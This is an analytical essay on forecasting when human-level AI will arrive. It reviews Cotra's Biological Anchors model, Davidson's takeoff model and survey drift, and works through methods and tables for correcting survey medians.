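Progress may not stay behind the scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast dates slightly earlier in August. In November METR roughly estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the model they had used less than three months earlier gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. All of these forecasters now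 expect that some time in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Forecasts that move this much in three months are hard to call biased in either direction, but they clearly have very wide errors.

### Why recent benchmark forecasts ran late when the famous forecasts ran early

The famous forecasts of the 1960s were made about twenty years ahead and were too early, while the benchmark forecasts of the 2020s were mostly made one to three years ahead and were too late. The length of the forecasts can't fully explain this difference, because researchers in 2016 and 2024 expected mathematical milestones to take about thirty to fifty years, and AI reached them, or came close, decades sooner.

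A forecast can be too early by any amount, but it can be too late by at most its own horizon, because the event cannot happen before the forecast. Simon's chess forecast, for example, had a horizon of ten years and was thirty years early. Average errors in years therefore tend to make forecasters look optimistic, and ratios are a fairer measure.

The subject of the forecast makes a bigger difference. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, usually marked automatically, so companies can train their models to do well on it. Designers also tend to set benchmarks just beyond what current systems can do, so a new one is often closer to being solved than its first scores suggest. Human-level AI requires abilities that nobody has written a test for. If it depends on several separate advances, it will not arrive until the last of them does. Prieto's results fit this, with forecast dates too late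 for benchmarks and too early for most other things. But Simon's chess forecast was thirty years too early, even though chess is a narrow target with clear rules.

The remaining factor is the money and computing power going into the field. Forecasters mostly extend the rate of progress they have seen, so their predicted dates will be too early if growth in these inputs then slows, and too late if it speeds up. Governments cut funding after the optimism of the 1960s. After 2016 investors put billions of dollars into AI, and the combined revenue of three leading companies grew almost fivefold in 2025. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 60% of the researchers surveyed said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. They named the falling cost of computing as the input that had mattered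 most over the previous decade. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model started from computing power, but it also gave dates that were too late.

Investment seems the best single explanation because it can account for errors in both directions. It also matters for forecasts made now, because spending cannot keep multiplying at recent rates. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February 2026 that they expected growth in both training compute and the human workforce to slow. A forecaster who extends the 2026 pace of progress for twenty years is assuming that AI's own contribution to research will make up for the slowdown.

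These explanations are still hard to tell apart because no long-range forecast of general ability made in the 2020s has reached its target date. People may now predict dates that are too late for benchmarks and too early for human-level AI.

### What has not arrived

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Workplace use has grown faster than expected, but from a low level. Most members of the expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Their median forecast for 2030 is 18% of working hours in the United States. Products that shop or book travel for consumers have struggled. For example, OpenAI tried letting people buy from Walmart inside ChatGPT, and Observer describes the results as underwhelming.

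The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer than adoption rates to measuring AI's ability at real jobs, since adoption can be slow even when AI can do the work. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for an earlier Claude model and an OpenAI model.

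That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. The best model still falls short of a professional on nearly six projects in ten, and every project on the index is work that someone can do remotely at a computer. HLMI would also require machines that can wire a house or operate on a patient more cheaply than people can.

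## A forecast from computing power that ran too late: Biological Anchors

Hans Moravec assumed in his 1988 forecast that human-level AI would follow once computers matched the brain's speed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to *train* such a system, and when someone could afford that much. Her report, usually known as Biological Anchors, gave a median date of 2052, thirty-two years ahead. Most people who study the question now expect an earlier date, so this is probably a rare long-range forecast of general AI that was too late. Cotra also wrote down her inputs, so later researchers could check many of them separately.

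The forecast was for "transformative AI", which Cotra defined in a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. HLMI, by contrast, is defined by what machines can do.

### How the calculation works

Cotra measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck, so the forecast date depends on when enough computation becomes affordable.

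In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) began by estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She used six comparisons with biology and gave each a probability of being about right.

| Comparison | What sets the amount of computation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | What one brain does while growing up | 5% |
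| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that learns from episodes of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with episodes of hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with episodes of months or years | 15% |
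| Evolution | What all animal brains did over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None | More than any of these | 10% |

The three neural-network comparisons, which have 65% of the probability between them, use the same formula:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *D*.

*F* is the computation the system does per second of its own experience. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *D* is the number of examples the system must learn from, about 22 trillion at the median. *H* is the length of each example in seconds. With *H* at 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Year-long examples would take a million times as much. Cotra's own medians ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸, and she called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty.

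Cotra then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computing power were enough, some company would probably have trained transformative AI already. She gave a 10% chance that all of the comparisons were too low, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The second part of the calculation is better algorithms, which let researchers reach the same result with less computation. Cotra's best guess was that the computation needed would halve about every two and a half years.

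The third part is how much computation someone could buy. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years too. She put the largest training budget at $1 billion in 2025 and expected it to double every two years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's output.

The requirement therefore falls each year while the affordable amount rises, and transformative AI becomes possible when the affordable amount reaches the requirement. Because Cotra had a spread of possible requirements, she got a probability for each year instead of a single date. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

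### Closing a gap of twelve powers of ten

A simplified version shows how much the date depends on the rate of growth. Better algorithms and more hardware both multiply what a developer can do, so they combine into one quantity, effective computation. Suppose it grows by the same factor every year. Then

years needed = gap in powers of ten / log₁₀(yearly growth factor).

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, Alexander describes the gap as twelve powers of ten, which would run from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to 10³⁵. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply yearly growth by a factor of about 2.5, the product of about 1.32 from cheaper hardware, 1.41 from larger budgets and 1.32 from better algorithms.

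| Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to close the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3 times | 25 | 2045 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

The first row is close to Cotra's actual median. Raising the rate from 2.5 to 3 brings the date forward by five years, and few people could be sure from a single year's data which rate was right.

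An error in the requirement matters less for each power of ten. Requiring ten times more computation delays the forecast date by two and a half years at the slowest rate in the table and by one year at the fastest. But estimates of the requirement differed by far more than a factor of ten. At the slowest rate, Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ gives 2040 and her long-horizon median of 10³⁸ gives 2058. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result. This is true of the median, but someone who firmly believed in one end of the range would have got a very different date.

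### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's review relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Effective computation had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6. The physical computation used in training grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year. Cotra had been fairly close on budgets and hardware prices, although she had not allowed for companies running each training job for longer. She had expected algorithms to become only 1.3 times as efficient each year.

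The expected rate of 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 that Cotra's later inputs imply, perhaps because she expected budgets to grow faster before 2025 than after it. Algorithms are the largest single source of error at either rate. Measured in powers of ten, they account for about three quarters of the shortfall if the expected rate was 3.6, and a little over half if it was 2.5.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, she also said that many inputs were not well pinned down.

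Cotra's main source for how quickly algorithms improve was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 1/44 of the computation, a halving about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system, for two reasons. Many researchers had been working directly on AlexNet's narrow, well-defined test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative system. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

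These reasons are sensible and resemble the usual advice to allow for overlooked difficulties, but here the adjustment made the forecast worse. It accounts for a little under a third of the error, measured in powers of ten. The rest came from using AlexNet as a guide, so Cotra's rate would have been much too low even without the adjustment. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few large efficiency gains left to find, while the most advanced models had much more room to improve.

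The figure of 3.0 is uncertain, but two other estimates are also far above 1.3. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 2.5 to 2.8 times a year for language models, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after the report, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She also raised her estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

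The main reason was that Cotra now required less of the system. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because that would quickly produce the rest. Such a system might also learn from short examples, which would reduce the computing power needed to train it. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which amounts to about two and a half years at the slowest rate in the table above.

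Cotra's main corrections did not include the rate of algorithmic progress, though she did expect extra investment to speed up research. One commenter asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year. So she moved the date a long way in what now looks like the right direction without directly fixing the largest error. Writing down a forecast's inputs makes it possible to find the one that failed, but only if someone later measures them.

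Cotra openly described the social pressures on the revision. A large change would make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to revise her forecast too slowly. But most of her social circle already believed in early dates, which encouraged her to revise it faster.

### Davidson's model and its report card

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, keeps Cotra's three factors and lets AI contribute to its own development. Systems that can do part of the research speed up the rest of it, and their success attracts more money. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that, in the model, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. In his 2026 review, he says this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Some readers thought even that was too early.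 Trent Kannegieter, for example, sent Davidson five arguments for later dates.

In his report card, Crox updated the model in two steps, starting from a version that put automation of the whole economy in 2040. He first raised the yearly growth in effective computation from about 2.5 times to about 12 times, which moved the date to late 2034.

Second, Crox re-estimated how much computing power would be required. Crox estimated that the best systems of 2024 could do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, with 2.5% as the central estimate. Davidson had assumed that a system able to do all the tasks would need about a million times as much computing power as one able to do 1% of them. Working up from the 2024 systems, Crox got a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in the original model. With both changes, the model gave a date of around 2030.

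Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures alone, but they account for only about half of the change. The other half comes from the 2.5%, a rough judgement based on a few tests and interviews, which Crox himself considered the more debatable step. His three scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035. The earliest looks too early, since 2026 is nearly over and AI still cannot do most physical work.

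### The dispute over method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had mocked the 2052 date with Platt's law, attacked the report at length in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that we can infer very little about the needs of one from the needs of the other. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought it was reasonable to predict that AI would come eventually, but that people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away.

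Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. He argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, people would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find them. AI would therefore arrive earlier than Cotra expected, either because existing methods worked sooner or because better ones replaced them.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions about how people would develop transformative AI that the report explicitly did not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended a more modest use of the model, to limit the range of plausible dates rather than to pick an exact one. Yudkowsky doubted that the model could do even this, since people who don't know how to build AI might need far more computation than biology did.

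Later evidence supports Yudkowsky's view that the forecast was too late, but so far it also supports Cotra's method. Alexander found that as of early 2026 no new approach had replaced the one Cotra extrapolated, and that progress had stayed smooth enough to measure. The main break he saw came around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation on each answer. He thinks this was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, though a reader who disagrees would give Yudkowsky more credit.

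Two other critics came closer to identifying the actual fault. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. His main concern was Moore's law, but he also called the algorithm forecast weak. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also complained that she had entered key rates as single numbers, which made the final range of dates too narrow. In the simplified version, allowing any rate between 2.5 and 10.7 would have produced dates from 2032 to 2050, even with a fixed requirement. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones Alexander now considers typical, so it was overconfident in addition to any bias it had.

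Other people could also replace individual inputs with their own, which was impossible with Simon's "twenty years". *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* substituted predictions from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* then judged the two sets of numbers one by one, and found the superforecasters' near-term hardware price predictions so far off that their later ones deserved little weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that models based on computation now centre on the 2030s, and recommends that independent institutions test them as rigorously as climate models.

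### Whether 2052 was too late

Alexander calls Cotra's conclusion twenty years too late, but transformative AI has not arrived, so he is comparing one forecast with another. His evidence that the corrected model works is that it gives 2030, which agrees with what many people now expect, but they could be wrong too.

| If transformative AI arrives in | Error of the 2052 forecast (years) | Stretch factor |
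| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | −22 | 0.3 |
| 2042 | −10 | 0.7 |
| 2060 | +8 | 1.25 |

Researchers have measured the growth in computation, and Cotra's rate was clearly too low, but nobody has measured how much computation is required. Growth may also slow. Crox expected budgets to become a serious constraint around 2030. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year until then and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, it reaches a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP in 2034 and Cotra's long-horizon median of 10³⁸ in 2042. In the second case, her forecast would be ten years too late instead of twenty.

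## How to correct a long-range forecast

Researchers could repair Cotra's model by replacing one input at a time, but a survey median has no inputs to replace, so anyone who thinks it is too early or too late has to change the date itself. The median of 2042 for HLMI, from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, is a good test case. The calculations below treat its horizon as exactly eighteen years, from December 2024 to December 2042.

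### Adding years or stretching the wait

A forecaster can add a fixed number of years, *b*, or multiply the horizon by a stretch factor, *k*:

corrected date = named date + *b*

corrected date = date of the forecast + *k* × horizon.

Adding nine years to the HLMI median and multiplying its horizon by 1.5 both give December 2051, so for a single forecast the choice hardly matters. The results differ when the forecaster applies the same correction to another horizon. If the panel expected a milestone in two years, adding nine would make the wait eleven years, while multiplying by 1.5 would make it three.

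Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years suits an error that is about the same size at every horizon, as may be the case with a difference in temperament between two groups of people. Multiplying the horizon suits delays that build up, such as those from steps nobody thought to list. Multiplying also cannot give a date before the forecast was made, whereas subtracting twenty years from an eighteen-year horizon would.

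The harder choice is which past record should supply the factor.

| Stretch factor | Corrected median for HLMI | A forecast with roughly this factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | Late 2035 | AI explaining its moves in a computer game (forecast in 2016 for 2026, achieved in 2022) |
| 1 | Late 2042 | No correction |
| 1.5 | Late 2051 | Turing's forecast of 1950 |
| 2 | Late 2060 | Minsky's forecast of 1967, at the lowest |

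The dates in the first and last rows are twenty-five years apart, which is longer than the horizon of the original forecast. One person could arrive at the first date and another at the last, and both could truthfully say they had corrected for past errors.

### Reference classes and the Treasury's uplifts

Reference-class forecasting is a more systematic way to take the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, developed it from Kahneman and Tversky's work. The forecaster chooses a class of similar finished projects and works out the ratio of actual to forecast time for each. Multiplying the new project's forecast time by the median ratio gives a schedule the project has a 50% chance of meeting. For an 80% chance, the forecaster uses the ratio that 80% of the past projects stayed within.

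The nine famous forecasts of human-level AI could serve as a reference class. The middle one has a minimum stretch factor between 2.0 and 2.3, which would put HLMI between 2060 and 2066. But Flyvbjerg's method needs finished projects with separate outcomes, and eight of these nine forecasts depend on much the same event, which has not yet happened.

The British Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists percentages to add to the estimated cost and duration of public projects to correct for optimism. They are based on a 2002 review of large public projects by the consultants Mott MacDonald. The upper percentage is for a project whose managers have not yet dealt with its main risks, and the lower one is what good management should achieve. The last column applies the upper percentage for duration to the HLMI forecast.

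| Project type | Uplift for duration | HLMI median at the upper figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2043 |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 2046 |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 2047 |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 2049 |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 2052 |

The equipment and development category, which includes new software and systems, seems the closest match to AI. Its upper uplift for duration is 54%, a stretch factor of 1.54. Its upper uplift for capital cost is 200%, so a forecaster who used that figure by mistake would triple the wait and get 2078.

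The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* says appraisers should base adjustments on data from past or similar projects, allow for what is unusual about the case, and use these generic percentages only when they lack better data. HLMI is also not a project in the Treasury's sense, because no manager has a plan for it with a list of remaining tasks. Most survey respondents are watching other people's work, much like the students who predicted when others would finish an exercise. Those predictions had a stretch factor of 0.8, which would bring HLMI forward to 2039.

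### Blending in an outside-view prior

In 2021 Tom Davidson proposed a method called a semi-informative prior, which needs no record of past forecasts. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at the details of a case. Davidson's uses little more than the fact that people have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 without success.

In the simplest version, each year of research is one attempt, and every attempt has the same unknown chance of succeeding. Suppose that someone in 1956 would have given the first year a chance of 1 in 300. After *n* years of failure, the chance that the next *m* years will fail too is

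(299 + *n*) / (299 + *n* + *m*).

Each year without success slightly lowers the estimated annual chance of success. By the end of 2024 there had been sixty-nine such years, so the estimated chance was 1 in 369 for 2025 and 18/386, or about 5%, for the whole period to December 2042. The median wait was 368 years.

Averaging that median with the survey's would make little sense. It is better to average the probabilities for each year, giving the prior a weight *w*:

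blended chance = (1 − *w*) × survey's chance + *w* × prior's chance.

This requires a probability from the survey for every year. A simple assumption is that HLMI has the same chance of arriving in any year until it does. An eighteen-year median then implies a chance of 3.8% a year. The 2023 survey allows a rough check. Adamczewski lists its published dates for HLMI as 2031 for a 20% chance, 2047 for 50% and 2110 for 80%. A constant yearly chance with the same median would put the 20% date at 2031 and the 80% date at 2079. The assumption therefore fits the early half of the researchers' forecast well but makes very late dates too unlikely.

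With a quarter of the weight on the prior, the blended median is autumn 2051, almost the same as with a stretch factor of 1.5. With half the weight on the prior, it is 2078. The method does not fix the weight, which is a matter of judgement, as is the first-year chance of 1 in 300.

Davidson also tried measuring attempts by research effort and computing power instead of years. Both have grown quickly, so this gives recent decades more weight and raises the probabilities. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a reasonable range of 1% to 18%. A prior like this helps restrain a forecaster who has a persuasive story about current systems. But it is meant as a starting point, and a forecaster who stops there ignores almost everything researchers have learned about AI since 1956.

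### Counting the years that have already passed

Two years of the survey's eighteen had gone by in December 2026 without HLMI, on the usual view. A forecaster should remove the probability that fell in those years and share it out among the years that remain. If *p* is the chance that HLMI would have arrived by now, the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a chance of

(1 + *p*) / 2.

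With a constant yearly chance, *p* is 7.4% after two years. The new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a 53.7% chance, which is December 2044. This is later than the original median by exactly the two years that passed.

Other forecasts with the same median shift much less. If the original forecast was a bell curve centred on December 2042 with a standard deviation of eight years, only about 2% of the probability fell before December 2026, so ruling out those dates moves the median by less than three months. If a forecaster reports only a median, other people therefore can't update it.

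This adjustment can only move a date later, because it is based solely on the fact that the event has not happened. In the same two years, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold. A forecaster who updates on the absence of HLMI but ignores this progress will be biased toward late dates.

### When two records disagree

A forecaster who cannot decide between an early record and a late one can give each some weight. Suppose the right stretch factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.6. With a constant yearly chance in each case, the median waits are 27 and 10.8 years, and the chance that HLMI has still not arrived after *t* years is

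½ × 2^(−*t*/27) + ½ × 2^(−*t*/10.8).

This falls to one half after 16.5 years, in the middle of 2041.

| Forecast | Wait for a 10% chance (years) | Wait for a 50% chance (years) | Wait for a 90% chance (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 2.7 | 18 | 60 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 4.1 | 27 | 90 |
| Factor of 0.6 | 1.6 | 10.8 | 36 |
| Equal mixture | 2.4 | 16.5 | 66 |

The median hardly moves because the two corrections nearly cancel (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Both tails get longer, so the mixture has a higher probability than the original forecast of HLMI arriving within two years, and of it taking more than sixty.

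The weights should change as time passes. After two years without HLMI, the slower case has become slightly more likely, at 52%, and the mixture's median has moved later, to autumn 2043. The change is small because a wait that long is almost equally likely in both cases. Watching for HLMI alone will not show which record to trust for a long time, and milestones are likely to be more informative.

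### The drift argument

The AI Impacts surveys suggest a correction that doesn't require a record of past errors. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, and each round gave an earlier date than the last. If a group can see that its date keeps moving earlier, it should expect the next date to be earlier too, and should adopt that earlier date now.

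The argument relies on the rule that the probability someone gives an event today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance of HLMI by the end of 2042. They are 80% sure that the next survey's estimate will be 60%, and think it will otherwise be 40%. The average is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, so their estimate should already be 56%.

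The rule applies to probabilities but only approximately to medians, which should move later as time passes without the event. If the yearly chance were constant and there were no other news, the 2016 median of 2061 would have moved to 2069 or 2070 by December 2024. The actual median at that point was more than 25 years earlier than that.

The median moved nineteen years earlier in about eight and a half years, or 2.2 years per year. If this drift were taken entirely at face value and extended, the median forecast date would equal the current date in mid-2030. At the faster rate between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, that would happen in spring 2028.

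The strongest reason not to do this is that most of the movement may come from one surprise. Twelve of the nineteen years of movement came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. Even forecasters who had used their evidence perfectly would have changed their forecasts a lot then, with no reason to expect another such change. Four surveys also give only three changes, which would all be toward earlier dates one time in eight by chance.

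Survey medians have sometimes moved later. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* summarised its respondents' median for high-level machine intelligence as 2040 to 2050, and several years later AI Impacts got 2061. The two surveys used different samples and definitions, but a reader in 2016 who extrapolated from them would have wrongly expected the medians to keep moving later.

The five-year move between the last two surveys is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, though AI progress also sped up in 2024. The argument gained some support in November 2026, when METR reported how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic and many forecasters shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should shorten but thought many of the forecasters were making up for earlier failures to update. The companies had been describing their own pace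 for months, and he asked what else people had expected METR to find.

If the drift continues at 2.2 years per year, a survey in December 2026 would have a median of about 2037 or 2038. A median that stayed in the 2040s would suggest that the drift had ended.

### Rules of thumb and signs that they are failing

A forecast should be corrected for selection bias only to the extent that selection affected it. AI Impacts put the bias in the predictions it had collected at "roughly decades", because optimistic groups had made a disproportionate share of them. According to Portfolio, the December 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. They didn't have to seek publicity to be included, and AGI researchers weren't singled out. Most of the correction for publication and for the AGI group therefore doesn't apply to this survey. That leaves the gap between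 the field and equally well-informed outsiders, which is very poorly measured.

A correction for selection bias may be wrong if people outside the suspect group give even earlier dates than those inside it, as superforecasters did for the eight-hour software tasks.

Forecasters should also answer the question in both directions, giving years for fixed probabilities and probabilities for fixed years. In the raw 2023 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that Adamczewski sets out, respondents asked for years gave medians of 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. Those asked for probabilities gave 10%, 30% and 50% for waits of 10, 20 and 40 years. A 50% chance was 20 years away in the first format and 40 in the second, so the format alone produced a stretch factor of 2.

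A similar comparison works for a single milestone. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to handle 3.4-hour software tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. At that pace, doubling about every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. They may have expected a slowdown, or may never have compared the two answers. When the two answers differ by more than the proposed correction, the panel has no settled date to correct, and reporting both is more honest.

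Milestones forecast by the same panel are the best source of a stretch factor because they reflect the same people's habits, but they still need care. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, which implies a factor of less than 0.1. The December 2024 researchers' forecast about unsolved mathematical problems had a factor of 0.06. Applying that factor to the same researchers' HLMI date would have moved it to January 2026.

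An impossible date or a wide spread of factors within one panel is a clear sign that the milestone is a poor match for the target. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by 2021 or 2022. If robots still could not do it at human speed in late 2026, the factor for laundry folding is at least 1.9, compared with 0.6 for explaining moves in a computer game. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task, so the slowest milestones may matter more than the average one.

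Epoch AI gives another reason to be cautious about correcting forecasts. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is far off, because they consider benchmarks weak evidence of how close it is. Correcting that person's benchmark forecasts would not resolve the disagreement about how benchmarks relate to HLMI.

Corrections can also overlap. The Treasury's worked examples, *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, have a separate chapter on optimism bias, risk and contingency. A builder who has already allowed three months for bad ground should not add the full uplift calculated from projects that bad ground delayed. In AI, a stretch factor from old forecasts already reflects selection, publicity and overlooked steps. Someone who adds nine years to the HLMI median for selection and then multiplies by 1.5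 gets mid-2065, but has corrected for part of the same bias twice.

Forecasters who correct toward earlier dates can also correct for the same error twice. The late benchmark forecasts and the drift of the medians partly reflect the same surprises, so multiplying the drift argument's five and a half years by 0.6, which gives spring 2028, counts those surprises twice. The researchers had also moved their own date seventeen years earlier by December 2024, so a factor from the 2022 survey may correct an error that they have already fixed. A forecaster who cannot name a different fault for each correction is probably correcting for the same one twice.

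### When one kind of error costs more

Even a perfectly corrected median may be the wrong date to plan for. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place when HLMI arrives. Each year without them costs *L*, and each year of keeping them ready too soon costs *E*. The total expected cost is lowest if the government aims for the date by which the chance of HLMI is

*E* / (*E* + *L*).

If being unprepared for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is four times as bad as being ready too soon, the date to be ready by is the one by which HLMI has a 20% chance of having arrived. Someone tempted to stop saving for retirement because they expect HLMI to make everyone rich should wait for the 80% date instead, if stopping too soon is four times as bad for them as stopping too late. Every row of the table except the mixture assumes a constant yearly chance of HLMI arriving.

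| Stretch factor | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
| Uncorrected | 2030 | 2042 | 2066 |
| Mixture of 0.6 and 1.5 | 2030 | 2041 | 2067 |
| 1.5 | 2033 | 2051 | 2087 |
| 2 | 2036 | 2060 | 2108 |

The government's target varies by only eight years, although the medians differ by twenty-five. People who disagree strongly about when HLMI is likely could therefore agree on when to be ready for it. The saver's range is much wider, at fifty-eight years, and the true range is probably wider still, because assuming a constant yearly chance of HLMI understates the probability that it arrives very late.

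*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reaches a similar view without a formula. The review recommends that planners prepare for early AGI even if they think it unlikely, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. It also recommends deciding in advance which events should make planners abandon their longer timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research.

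### Who would move the date which way

People who emphasize past failures would use a factor of 1.5 or more and expect HLMI in the 2050s or later. They can cite the forecasts of the 1960s and recent misses, such as four out of five settled predictions on AI Forecast Ledger. Their correction is hardest to defend when applied to a large survey, because both records consist mostly of bold public statements by a few well-known people.

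Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects a longer wait than many colleagues, but his reason has little to do with old forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research so much that progress accelerates rapidly without more computing power or data. Erdil thought the evidence for it was too weak. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

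In an earlier podcast, Erdil expected AI to take thirty to thirty-five years or more to drive substantial economic growth, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. That forecast had a different target, but his view has probably shifted a lot. The new date is two years earlier than the uncorrected HLMI median and 58 years earlier than the same survey's date for automating every occupation. Multiplying the survey's wait by 1.5 would now give a date eleven years later than that of Erdil, one of the better-known sceptics of a rapid takeoff.

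Erdil's two numbers also illustrate the effect of conditioning. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation with it, they imply a 30% chance of full automation between 2029 and 2040. If 2029 begins without an explosion and the yearly chance of full automation is constant after that, Erdil's median would move to about 2045, even if none of Erdil's other views changed.

Forecasters who stress recent underestimates would move the survey's date earlier. Todd notes that even *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, underestimated revenue. It forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected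 AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. If HLMI arrived by 2030, the stretch factor for the December 2024 survey would be about 0.3.

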